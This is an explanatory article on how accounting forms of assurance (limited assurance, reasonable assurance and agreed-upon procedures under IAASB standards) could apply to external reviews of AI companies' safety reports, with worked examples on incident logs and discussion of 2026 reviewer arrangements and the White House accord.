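# Limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures in external reviews of AI safety reports

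## AI safety reports and the reviews companies commission of them

In an external review of an AI safety report, an outside reviewer examines what an AI company has published about how it manages the safety of its models. Companies invite these reviews partly because readers cannot check the reports for themselves. Most of the evidence is in the company's internal systems, and the company may have good reasons to keep it there. The reviewer looks at some of that evidence and signs its own report, which may list the procedures it performed and the result of each, or give a conclusion based on either a lot of work or rather little. Accountants have long had separate names and near-standard wordings for these cases, but AI companies and their reviewers have no common wording yet.

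### What developers publish

Developers of the most capable models publish several kinds of safety document. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a standing policy that sets out the risks the company watches for, the point at which it will add safeguards, and who decides. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes how the developer tested the model, what it found, and which safeguards it applied. A risk report is the developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes documents under that name, and outside organisations have reviewed some of them.

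Test results take up much of this material: whether a model can find flaws in software, for instance, or help someone make a pathogen. Checking those results takes specialists who can rerun or criticise the tests, and it is a separate subject. The same documents also contain statements about the company itself, meaning its safety processes, controls, incidents, staffing and governance. These statements are non-capability safety information. Typical examples are:

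- the number of serious safety incidents in a period, and how quickly the company closed them
- whether the responsible executive or committee signed off on a model before its release, and on what date
- the results of a staff survey, such as the share of employees who feel able to raise a safety concern
- how many people have access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and how often the company checks that list
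- how many employees work full time on safety
- how often the board committee in charge of safety met, and which reports it received.

A reviewer can examine many of these statements with methods that accountants and security assessors already use, such as reading logs, comparing dates, interviewing staff and retracing a sample of approvals. The statements are not always easy to separate from test results. For example, if a company has a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, a reviewer could use system records to check whether the company kept it on all year, which is non-capability safety information, but testers would need to find out whether a determined user can get past it.

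### The parties to a review

The company prepares the safety report and is responsible for its contents. The reviewer examines all or part of the report and signs the result. The company usually pays the reviewer, though a customer, an investor or a regulator could. The intended users are the people the company and the reviewer expect to find the report useful. They might include business customers choosing a supplier, the company's own board, regulators, investors and the public.

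The company chooses the reviewer, negotiates how much the reviewer may see and decides which chapters the review will cover. Most intended users have no part in these arrangements, and the company has an interest in a favourable result. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Financial audit has the same difficulty because the audited company pays its auditor. The accounting profession has responded with independence rules and outside inspection of auditors' work.

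In AI reviews, such rules still mostly depend on what each company and reviewer promise. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) goes further and asks for disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, defined criteria, and independent quality review of the assessors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but her example is still useful. In it, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, performs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the same firm helped to design the controls, readers have reason to doubt its objectivity. If the major risks lay outside the scope, customers may take the limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system, even if the evaluator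 is honest and competent.

### Criteria and material misstatement

Suppose a developer states in its safety report that it logged 48 serious safety incidents in the six months to 30 June and closed 45 of them within 30 days. A reader would probably conclude that the developer deals with about 94% of its serious incidents within a month.

The developer has to define the statement's terms before anyone can check it. It has to decide what makes an incident serious, and whether "closed" means that an engineer fixed the underlying fault or only that somebody changed the status of a ticket. It also has to decide whether the 30 days run from the event itself or from the day an employee logged it, which could be weeks later. Finally, it needs a rule for incidents that are still open but not yet late when the period ends on 30 June, such as one logged on 20 June.

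The answers to these questions are the criteria, the stated benchmarks for measuring the reported information. Two developers with identical events could apply different criteria and publish different figures without either making an error, so readers need to see the criteria next to the figure. The reviewer needs them too, because without them it can only compare the developer's number with its own idea of a serious incident, which another reviewer might not share.

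A misstatement is an error or omission in the reported information. It is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of the report's intended users. Suppose the developer closed 44 incidents in time but miscounted by one. The true rate would be about 92%, and probably no customer would act differently. If it closed only 30 in time, the true rate would be about 63%, and many customers would want to know why. Omissions can also be material. Suppose staff left 12 serious incidents out of the log and closed none of them within 30 days. Every figure about the 48 logged incidents would be right, but the rate across all 60 would be 75%.

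Materiality also depends on the kind of incident omitted. If the log lacked only the theft of a model's weights, the omission would very likely be material, although it would barely change the percentage. Financial auditors often set a materiality threshold as a share of profit or revenue. There is no such obvious base for a count of safety incidents, so the reviewer has to judge what would matter to particular users. A retailer that wants a chatbot for its website and a government agency worried about cyberattacks could reasonably set different thresholds.

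### Three forms of report

Accountants distinguish three kinds of report that a reviewer could issue on the developer's statement. They differ mainly in who decides what work the reviewer does and in how the report ends.

| Form of report | Who chooses the work | How the report ends |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | The company, or whoever else commissions the work, agrees a list of procedures with the reviewer | A factual finding for each procedure, and no conclusion |
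| Limited assurance | The reviewer, who does less work than for reasonable assurance | Nothing came to the reviewer's attention to suggest that the information is materially wrong |
| Reasonable assurance | The reviewer, who gathers enough evidence for a positive opinion | In the reviewer's opinion, the company has properly prepared the information |

For the 48 incidents, an agreed procedure might be to open every record in the log and compare the opening and closing dates. The reviewer would report how many of the 48 records have dates 30 days or less apart. The reviewer would not conclude that the developer's statement is fair, and would search for incidents missing from the log only if the agreed procedures included that. The reader has to decide whether the procedures were sufficient.

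Under either kind of assurance, the reviewer decides what to check, based on where the statement could be wrong, including through missing incidents. Limited assurance involves less of this work than reasonable assurance, and the reviewer concludes only that it found nothing to suggest the statement is materially wrong. With reasonable assurance, the reviewer states a positive opinion. A reader who sees only the words "independently reviewed" in a press release cannot tell whether the company bought agreed-upon procedures, limited assurance or reasonable assurance.

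### The pledges of September 2026 and the White House accord

The choice between these forms mattered little while outside reviews were rare and each company arranged them as it liked. In September 2026 several companies promised to make such reviews regular. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their organisations, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

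Anthropic acted on its pledge on 15 October by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The access is roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, NDTV reports, but it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the withheld text.

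Other evaluators have weaker terms than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. An evaluator in the lowest tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. One in the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

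These terms took some bargaining. Reuters had reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publication without delay, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The final arrangement partly met METR's proposals, at least in the highest tier.

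Access and publication rights do not determine how an evaluator words its conclusions. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks of building its models because it cannot publish everything relevant itself. Some of the material could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Since the evidence may never become public, readers depend on the evaluator's wording more than readers of an ordinary audit report do. But a "reasoned conclusion" could mean either a cautious statement that the evaluator noticed nothing wrong or a firm opinion that the company's account is right.

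The second development was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which President Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies committed to four "layers of controls and audits", quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. First, each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as their developers intend). Second, an internal team is to make sure that those controls work. Third, the company is to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Fourth, an independent committee of its board is to receive reports from all the other layers and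 see that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, the external party is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This largely concerns non-capability safety information and provides a rough criterion, but each company decides what is intended for its own controls. Unless the signatories agree on a common minimum, a company with modest ambitions for its controls could meet the test more easily than a company with demanding ones.

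The accord's published wording prescribes no form of report. Its four layers do not mention limited assurance, reasonable assurance or agreed-upon procedures, and they do not require the external party's report to be public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories set up no common government-appointed auditor and chose no single testing methodology. In passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they undertook to meet and "establish standards and best practices", and allowed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Read literally, an assessment of whether controls operate as intended has to conclude whether they do, and an agreed-upon procedures report gives no such conclusion. A company could still commission such a report and claim to have kept its promise,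 and because the accord is not law, no authority could reject the report under it.

Desai also complains that the signatories did not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. Accountants are already entering this field. Desai mentions a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service provider's controls over matters such as data security, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter.

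The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 and set deadlines, according to a White House statement cited in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to form its internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and each will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

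If the companies keep to this timetable, some will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor can accept the work then, but it cannot yet know all the criteria it will have to apply. The outside party's task also changed slightly between the two texts, from assessing whether controls operate as intended (September) to monitoring model safety (December). Monitoring sounds like a continuing task and could extend well beyond controls. The December statement, as Reuters relayed it, did not specify what form the auditor's report should take.

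## Limited assurance and the negative form of its conclusion

Most of the settled wording for limited assurance comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants in many countries. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) applies to assurance on anything other than historical financial information. The standard's examples include sustainability performance and compliance with a law. A developer's statement about its safety incidents could also come under the standard if the developer has suitable criteria.

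### The definition in ISAE 3000

Under paragraph 12 of the standard, the reviewer in any assurance engagement aims to gather enough evidence for a conclusion that will increase the intended users' confidence in the reported information. The paragraph distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance by the risk the reviewer accepts, the work the reviewer does and the wording of the conclusion.

Engagement risk is the chance that the reviewer gives a clean conclusion on information that is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance requires the reviewer to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level, while limited assurance allows a higher level of risk if it is acceptable in the circumstances.

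Several things have to go wrong before a reader receives a clean conclusion on wrong information. In the example of the 48 incidents, an engineer might enter the wrong closing date, the safety team's own check of the log might miss the mistake, and the reviewer might never open that record. The IAASB calls the risks of these three failures inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. The reviewer directly influences only detection risk. Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk, because reviewers test samples and rely on judgment.

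A reviewer giving limited assurance does less work than one giving reasonable assurance, and often different work. It may open fewer records, rely more on interviews and on comparing figures, and rely less on testing the company's controls or getting outside evidence. Suppose the number of serious incidents halved between the first quarter and the second. The reviewer could ask the head of safety why, and consider whether the answer fits what it already knows about the company. It could also work from quarterly totals where a reviewer giving reasonable assurance would want monthly ones.

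Limited assurance also requires the reviewer to know less about the company's systems. The reviewer must consider the process that produced the incident figures, whereas for reasonable assurance it must evaluate the design of the controls over those figures and establish that the company has put them in place. To do this, it must do more than ask the staff responsible.

Limited assurance only slightly relaxes the reviewer's duty to investigate signs of a material error. If the reviewer learns of something that makes it believe the information may be materially wrong, it must do more work until it decides either that the matter probably does not make the information materially wrong or that it does. For instance, if an engineer mentions a serious incident that is missing from the log, the reviewer must investigate even if its plan covered only closing dates. Agreed-upon procedures carry no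 equivalent duty to widen the work until the reviewer can reach a conclusion.

### How much assurance is "limited"?

The definition also sets a minimum. The reviewer must plan to obtain a level of assurance that is "meaningful" in its professional judgment. Assurance is meaningful if it is likely to raise the intended users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". In its guidance on the definition (paragraphs A4 to A7), the IAASB explains that limited assurance can range from just above this minimum to just below reasonable assurance.

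Limited assurance covers a wide range of work. One reviewer might spend a few days interviewing the incident manager, reading the log and recalculating the percentage. Another might spend six weeks comparing 30 incidents with engineering records and searching system alerts for unlogged incidents. Both could sign the same conclusion if neither found a problem and the first reviewer's work was enough to be meaningful.

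The IAASB puts no percentages on the range, describing the level of assurance as "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". It leaves the reviewer to judge what is meaningful in each case, based on factors such as whether users expect a quick and cheap conclusion and what is common practice for similar information. Such practice hardly exists yet for AI safety reports. The company may ask for particular procedures, but the reviewer may decide that others are needed.

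The level of assurance that users of an AI safety report need probably depends most on the harm that a wrong conclusion could do to them. The greater the harm, the more assurance they need for it to be meaningful, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. A statement that nobody has copied a model's weights without permission could require reasonable assurance. Limited assurance would probably be enough for the number of safety training sessions held in a year.

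The report must include an informative summary of the work, because the conclusion alone does not show where in the range an engagement falls. Under paragraph 69(k), the summary must state that the procedures were less extensive than for reasonable assurance and that the resulting assurance is "substantially lower". It is ordinarily more detailed than the summary in a reasonable assurance report. The reviewer may also list procedures it omitted but would normally perform for reasonable assurance.

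For the incident log, a useful summary would give how many records the reviewer opened, how it chose them, what it compared the closing dates with, and whether it looked for unlogged incidents or only asked about them. A sentence such as "we made inquiries and performed analytical procedures" would fit both the few days of interviews and the six weeks of tracing. The IAASB warns against summaries so short that they become ambiguous and against overstating the work.

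### Two clean conclusions

The first row of the table gives the two tests in paragraph 72 for a clean conclusion, one for each level of assurance, and the second row applies them to the 48 incidents.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer has to conclude | The company prepared the information in accordance with the criteria, in all material respects | The reviewer's work brought nothing to its attention that makes it believe the company failed to do so |
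| Possible wording for the 48 incidents | "In our opinion, the developer has properly prepared, in all material respects, its statement that it closed 45 of 48 serious incidents within 30 days, based on its published incident criteria." | "Based on our procedures and the evidence we gathered, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer has not properly prepared, in all material respects, its statement that it closed 45 of 48 serious incidents within 30 days, based on its published incident criteria." |

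The wording on the right is the negative form. The reviewer reports what they noticed, so the value of the conclusion depends on where they looked. A reviewer who had opened no records could truthfully say that nothing had come to their attention. Under ISAE 3000, that reviewer could not issue the conclusion, because they would not have done enough work to obtain meaningful assurance. If a review does not follow the standard, readers can judge the conclusion only by the reviewer's description of the work.

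The phrase "in all material respects" appears in both columns, so neither conclusion guarantees that every closing date is right. Both conclusions also cover only the six months to 30 June. A reviewer that signs in August gives no conclusion about whether the developer will close incidents as quickly in the autumn.

A reviewer's report can contain both forms of conclusion. If a safety report covers several subjects, the reviewer may give a separate conclusion on each, with different levels of assurance. For example, a developer could buy reasonable assurance on the list of people with access to its model weights and limited assurance on its incident figures.

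### What a sample of the log can reveal

To illustrate the difference between more and less work, suppose that 3 of the 48 closing dates are wrong. The reviewer chooses records at random and recognises a wrong date whenever it opens the record, perhaps because an engineering system shows when the repair went live.

If the reviewer opens 15 records, 33 stay unopened. The chance that the first wrong record is among the unopened ones is 33 in 48. If it is, the chance for the second is 32 in 47, and then 31 in 46 for the third. The chance of missing all three is therefore:

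33/48 × 32/47 × 31/46 ≈ 0.32

A sample of 15 misses every error about 32% of the time. With a sample of 30, only 18 records stay unopened:

18/48 × 17/47 × 16/46 ≈ 0.05

So doubling the sample reduces the chance of missing all three errors to about 5%.

A reader's confidence after a clean sample should also depend on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the log contains these three errors and an 80% chance that it contains none. Out of 1,000 such logs, 200 would have the errors and 800 would not. A sample of 15 would come back clean for all 800 correct logs and for about 63 of the faulty ones, so about 7% of the clean results (63 of 863) would be misleading. With a sample of 30, about 9 of the faulty logs would look clean, and about 1% of the clean results would be misleading.

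Larger errors are much easier to catch. If the developer had closed only 30 incidents in time, 15 of the dates behind its figure of 45 would be wrong. A random sample of 15 records would miss all of them only about once in 1,000 attempts. Three wrong dates are harder to find, but they matter less. If all three incidents closed late, the true rate would be about 88% instead of 94%, and the reviewer would have to judge whether that difference is material to users.

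These percentages do not measure how much assurance each level provides. The 20% is an invented starting point, and the arithmetic covers one procedure and one type of error. A real reviewer would also weigh interviews, the quality of the developer's controls and the honesty of its staff, and would have no comparable probabilities for them. This is one reason to accept the IAASB's view that the level of assurance does not ordinarily reduce to a number.

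Neither sample would reveal incidents that nobody logged, and neither would opening all 48 records. Every date in the log could be correct even if staff had left out 12 serious incidents, as in the earlier example. Omissions count as misstatements under ISAE 3000, so the reviewer has to consider them at either level of assurance.

To find incidents missing from the log, the reviewer needs to start from another source, such as a week of automated alerts, a set of customer complaints or the on-call engineers' messages, and check whether each serious event has an entry in the log. For limited assurance, it might do this for a short period, or it might only ask staff whether the log is complete. A reader should be able to tell from the summary of work which it did.

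### Qualified, adverse and withheld conclusions

A reviewer must modify its conclusion if the information is materially wrong, or if it could not get the evidence it needed and the effect could be material. The form of the modification depends on how widespread the problem is.

| Problem | Material but contained | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The information is materially wrong | Qualified conclusion ("except for" the matter) | Adverse conclusion |
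| The reviewer cannot get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion ("except for" the possible effects) | Disclaimer: the reviewer gives no conclusion |

A reviewer judges a problem to be pervasive if it is not confined to particular parts of the information, affects a substantial proportion of it, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to users' understanding. Whether a problem is pervasive therefore depends partly on the scope of the engagement. If a developer overstates its full-time safety staff in a long safety report and refuses to correct the number, a reviewer of the whole report might give a qualified conclusion that takes exception only to that number. If the review covered only the staffing figure, an adverse conclusion would be more likely.

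In a qualified conclusion under limited assurance, the reviewer keeps the negative form, stating that, except for the staffing figure, nothing came to its attention. An adverse conclusion is direct. In the IAASB's example, the reviewer concludes that the company's statement "does not present fairly" its compliance. By then the reviewer has done enough extra work to know that the statement is wrong, though not enough to give a positive opinion that a statement is right.

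Missing evidence is a scope limitation. It can arise by accident, as when the developer has lost an old system's records, or from timing, as when a reviewer hired in July needed to observe an incident drill in May. The developer can also impose it by refusing access. If the developer withheld the files on 6 of the 48 incidents because they concerned a government customer, the reviewer would have to consider whether those six could change the result. It could then qualify its conclusion for their possible effects, decline to give a conclusion if it judged the gap pervasive, or withdraw from the work where the law allows.

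A refusal does not create a scope limitation if the reviewer can get adequate evidence in another way. The limits on METR's access at Anthropic would probably not affect a conclusion about how often a board committee met. But METR cannot see customer data, so the limits could well affect a conclusion about incidents in which a model leaked that data. If evidence is redacted only from the published report, the reviewer has still seen it and can reach a conclusion.

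Some rules are meant to stop a company from using the terms of the engagement to influence the result. The reviewer must refuse an assurance engagement if the company limits the work in a way that the reviewer believes will lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires the reviewer to accept. If the company adds a limit later, withdrawing may be appropriate. The reviewer also cannot agree to change the terms without a reasonable justification, and if it agrees, it must not disregard the evidence it already has. These rules would make it difficult for a developer that expected a qualified opinion to avoid one by switching to a narrower engagement.

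If a reviewer modifies its conclusion because of a problem with the evidence, such as missing records, but also knows that the information is materially wrong, it has to describe both the evidence problem and the error.

### Later standards and the American wording

The IAASB published the final version of ISSA 5000, its standard for sustainability information, in November 2024, according to its *Proposed ISSA 5000*. FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* reports that ISSA 5000 is set to replace ISAE 3000 for sustainability assurance. An AI safety report would not usually count as sustainability information, although a company could include some of the same facts, such as staffing or governance, in a sustainability report. ISAE 3000 remains the more natural choice for other subjects.

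The newer standard keeps the negative form. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), non-binding guidance from the board's staff, contains a limited and a reasonable assurance report on the same fictional company. In the limited assurance report, the reviewer concludes that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the company's disclosures are not fairly presented. In the reasonable assurance report, the equivalent sentence begins with "In our opinion".

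ISSA 5000 differs from ISAE 3000 in the material surrounding the conclusion. It requires a limited assurance report to have a section headed "Summary of Work Performed", whereas ISAE 3000 requires the summary but no particular heading. The staff also advise against describing the procedures as if the reviewer had agreed them with management, since that could make the report look like one on agreed-upon procedures.

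The illustrative reports describe more demanding work for limited assurance than ISAE 3000 requires. Under ISAE 3000, the reviewer identifies the areas where a material misstatement is likely to arise. In the illustrative reports, the reviewer assesses the risks of material misstatement for each disclosure and gains an understanding of the company's relevant controls. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer also assesses the separate claims within a disclosure, such as that a count is accurate and complete. The illustrative reports for both levels of assurance cover misstatements due to fraud as well as error, and include a warning that fraud is harder to detect because it can involve forgery, collusion or deliberate omissions.

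When a report combines limited and reasonable assurance, only the limited part needs a separate summary of work. The IAASB's staff noticed that readers might therefore think the reviewer did more work for that part than for the reasonable part. The staff suggest including a paragraph that explains the wide range of limited assurance. They also change the wording for cases where the reviewer disclaims a conclusion. The reviewer then writes that it was "engaged to conduct" the work, because it never obtained the assurance that a completed engagement would give.

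American accountants use slightly different words. The AICPA's standard, AT-C section 210, which was revised in 2020 by SSAE 22, uses the term "review engagement", which is narrower than the everyday word "review". According to Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020), the accountant reports whether it "is aware of any material modifications that should be made" to the information. For the 48 incidents, a clean conclusion might be that the accountant is not aware of any material modifications the developer should make to its statement for it to follow the published criteria. ISAE 3000's examples of limited assurance include a very similar sentence, so a reader can treat the two as equally strong.

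The word "audit" confuses readers more than these differences do. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), an audit is ordinarily an engagement on financial statements, and an audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance. A reader with this meaning in mind could easily expect a positive opinion from anyone called an AI company's "external auditor", but neither the White House accord nor the deadlines that followed it require such an opinion.

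### The AI Assurance Levels

AI researchers have adopted the term "limited assurance" for a scale of their own. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an AI audit supports. Their audits would cover test results as well as company processes. The levels differ mainly in how long the auditor works, what it can access and how much it relies on the company's statements.

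| Level | Time and access | Reliance on the company | Subject of the sample conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Usually a few weeks to a few months, with access to versions of one system and some internal information | Heavy: the auditor largely accepts what the company says | Whether a system can help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least, with internal documents, decision records and interviews across the company | Less: the auditor draws mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it | Whether the company's test results can be reproduced, and whether it followed its release procedure |
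| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with authority to examine any activity | Little: the auditor monitors the company continuously and can detect most concealment | Whether the company has undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous, with inspections and checks on hardware | Almost none: the auditor looks for deliberate deception | Whether the company is complying with agreed limits on dangerous training |

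The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. It said AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment, but called this uncertain.

The sample conclusion for AAL-1 resembles the negative form. After a three-week evaluation, the auditor writes that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". But this conclusion is about what a system can do, whereas an accountant's limited assurance conclusion is about whether information that somebody has measured against criteria, such as a count of incidents, is materially wrong. The AAL-1 conclusion mentions no such information or criteria, and readers must interpret "reliably" for themselves.

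An accountant can also measure a subject against suitable criteria and give a conclusion on it directly, so this approach could in principle cover evaluations of AI systems. The evaluator would have to define in advance what counts as reliable help with a novel attack, then gather enough evidence to support a conclusion under that definition. Brundage and colleagues do not require this for AAL-1.

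### Should AI reviewers borrow the label?

There are good reasons to use the term "limited assurance". Investors and company boards already see it in sustainability reports, and may know that it is weaker than a financial audit. Like an accountant giving limited assurance, an AAL-1 auditor does less work than they would at a higher level, and may rely heavily on interviews and explanations from staff. The label is honest and more informative than "independently reviewed". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, and they list what it cannot detect, including gaps between a company's documents and its actual practice.

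The paper and ISAE 3000 use "limited assurance" to mean different things. Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance can extend to just below reasonable assurance, so it might include much of what the paper calls moderate assurance. Accepting the company's statements largely at face value would also be hard to reconcile with the standard. The accountant must plan the work with professional scepticism and, if there is doubt about the reliability of the evidence, decide what further work would resolve it.

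AAL-1 also differs from limited assurance on independence. The paper allows lighter independence requirements at AAL-1 than at the higher levels. ISAE 3000 lets the reviewer do less work for limited assurance, but it does not relax the ethical rules. Someone who knows the accounting term could therefore assume that an AAL-1 auditor is more independent than they are.

The case against borrowing the "limited assurance" label seems stronger for statements about incidents, staffing or governance. A real limited assurance engagement could cover these statements, so readers have the most reason to mistake a review with that label for one. Labelling the review "AAL-1" and describing the time and access involved would give readers nearly everything useful in the paper's label without the confusion.

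A reviewer does not have to be an accountant to give limited assurance in the IAASB's sense. ISAE 3000 allows for other competent reviewers, on conditions that apply at both levels:

- The reviewer follows ethical and independence requirements at least as demanding as the accountants' code. These have to cover matters such as fees, business relationships, gifts, other services sold to the client and staff who previously worked for it.
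- The reviewer belongs to an organisation with a quality-control system at least as demanding as the accountants' standard.
- The person in charge has extensive training and practical experience in assurance, and knows enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion.
- The report names the ethical and quality-control requirements that the reviewer applied in place of the accountants' own.

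The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* explains that ISSA 5000 is likewise open to reviewers outside the accounting profession. An AI evaluation group might find it easy to supply the technical knowledge but harder to meet the other requirements. Anthropic favours a ban on holding equity in the company, but this would address only one of the threats to independence that the accountants' code covers. An accounting firm would have the opposite problem. It could hire AI specialists, but it would remain solely responsible for the conclusion and would need to understand their work well enough to judge it.

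A reviewer may claim compliance with ISAE 3000 only if it has met all the relevant requirements. The IAASB warns in paragraph A170 that imprecise wording, such as saying the work was done "by reference to ISAE 3000", may mislead readers. A reviewer that meets only some of the requirements can still publish a careful account of what it examined and found, without citing the standard.

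## Agreed-upon procedures: reporting what was done and found

A reviewer can follow an accounting standard without giving a conclusion. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400, governs agreed-upon procedures engagements whose terms were agreed since January 2022. It covers almost any subject, and its non-financial examples include airline passenger numbers, greenhouse gas emissions and the destruction of counterfeit goods.

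Companies already use such engagements to check their performance figures. *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes a company whose management reports quarterly on its financial and non-financial targets. Once a year, the shareholders appoint a reviewer to compare the figures with the underlying data, check whether the listed controls are in place and report management's explanation of any differences. A reviewer could check a developer's incident figures in much the same way.

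### How an engagement runs

Before accepting an engagement, the reviewer finds out its purpose. The engaging party (whoever commissions the work) must acknowledge that the procedures suit that purpose. The reviewer must also expect to get the information it needs and be able to describe the procedures and their results objectively. The previous version of the standard had none of these conditions, according to the IAASB staff's explanation of the revision, *Basis for Conclusions* (2020).

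The two sides then record the terms in an engagement letter, which states the subject matter, the purpose, the intended users, and the nature, timing and extent of each procedure. For the 48 incidents, the letter would have to specify which records the reviewer opens and what the reviewer compares them with, because "check the closing dates" would be too vague.

The reviewer performs the procedures as written and cannot decide halfway through to check fewer records than agreed. If a procedure has to change, both sides must agree to amended terms, and the new procedure must meet the same conditions as the old one. The reviewer still uses some judgment. For example, if it is comparing dates and finds an email about a serious incident that is not in the log, it has to decide what to do and might propose an extra procedure.

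Finally, the reviewer reports a finding for each procedure, with details of any exceptions. A finding is a factual result, not an opinion or recommendation, and another reviewer who repeats the procedure should reach an equivalent one. If the developer also wants advice on running its log, the reviewer must keep that advice clearly separate from the findings.

The IAASB provides a sample report on a company's purchasing. The reviewer inspects 37 contracts worth more than $25,000 each and finds that the company awarded one, worth $65,000, without seeking bids. The reviewer includes management's explanation, an urgent deadline, but does not evaluate it.

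### What the report must state

The title has to identify the document as an agreed-upon procedures report. Besides the procedures and findings, the report must include statements that:

- the engagement is not an assurance engagement, so the reviewer expresses no opinion or assurance conclusion
- if the reviewer had performed more procedures, it might have found and reported other matters
- the engaging party has acknowledged that the procedures are appropriate for the purpose
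- the reviewer makes no representation about whether they are appropriate
- the findings are the factual results of the procedures
- the report has a particular purpose, which it names, and may not suit another
- the developer, or whoever else is responsible for the subject matter, remains responsible for it
- the reviewer followed ISRS 4400, an ethics code and a quality-control system
- the reviewer complied with named independence requirements, or had none to comply with.

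The first two statements probably matter most to readers of a safety report. A finding that all 48 closing dates match looks like good news about how the developer handles incidents, but the reviewer has formed no view on how the developer handles them. An earlier draft of the standard had the reviewer state that the work was neither reasonable nor limited assurance. The IAASB replaced this with the simpler "not an assurance engagement" because of concern that users might not understand the two terms.

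As under ISAE 3000, the reviewer does not have to be an accountant but must follow ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants.

### Acceptable and risky words

Each procedure and finding must be described in terms that are "clear, not misleading, and not subject to varying interpretations". The standard gives eight verbs that may be acceptable: confirm, compare, agree, trace, inspect, inquire, recalculate and observe. "Agree" means checking that two figures match, and "trace" means following an entry to another record. Each verb describes an action a reader can picture the reviewer doing. The procedure still needs detail, because "inspect the incident records" does not specify which records or what the reviewer looked for.

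The standard also lists words that may cause trouble, depending on the context.

| Risky wording | Why it is risky |
|---|---|
| "audit", "review", "assurance", "opinion", "conclusion", "present fairly" | These terms belong to assurance engagements, so readers may think they are getting one |
| "we certify", "we verify", "we have ensured" | The reviewer appears to vouch for the result |
| "such procedures as we considered necessary" | Readers cannot tell what the reviewer did |
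| "material", "significant" | Two reviewers could draw the line in different places |
| "discuss", "evaluate", "test", "analyze", "examine", with no further detail | Readers do not know how much work the reviewer did; "discuss", for instance, needs the names or roles of the people and the questions asked |
| "in our view", "from our perspective" | The result sounds like a judgment rather than a fact |

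The word "review" is especially awkward because AI companies may use it for almost any outside examination. If a law requires an unclear word and the parties cannot change it, the reviewer can define it in the report.

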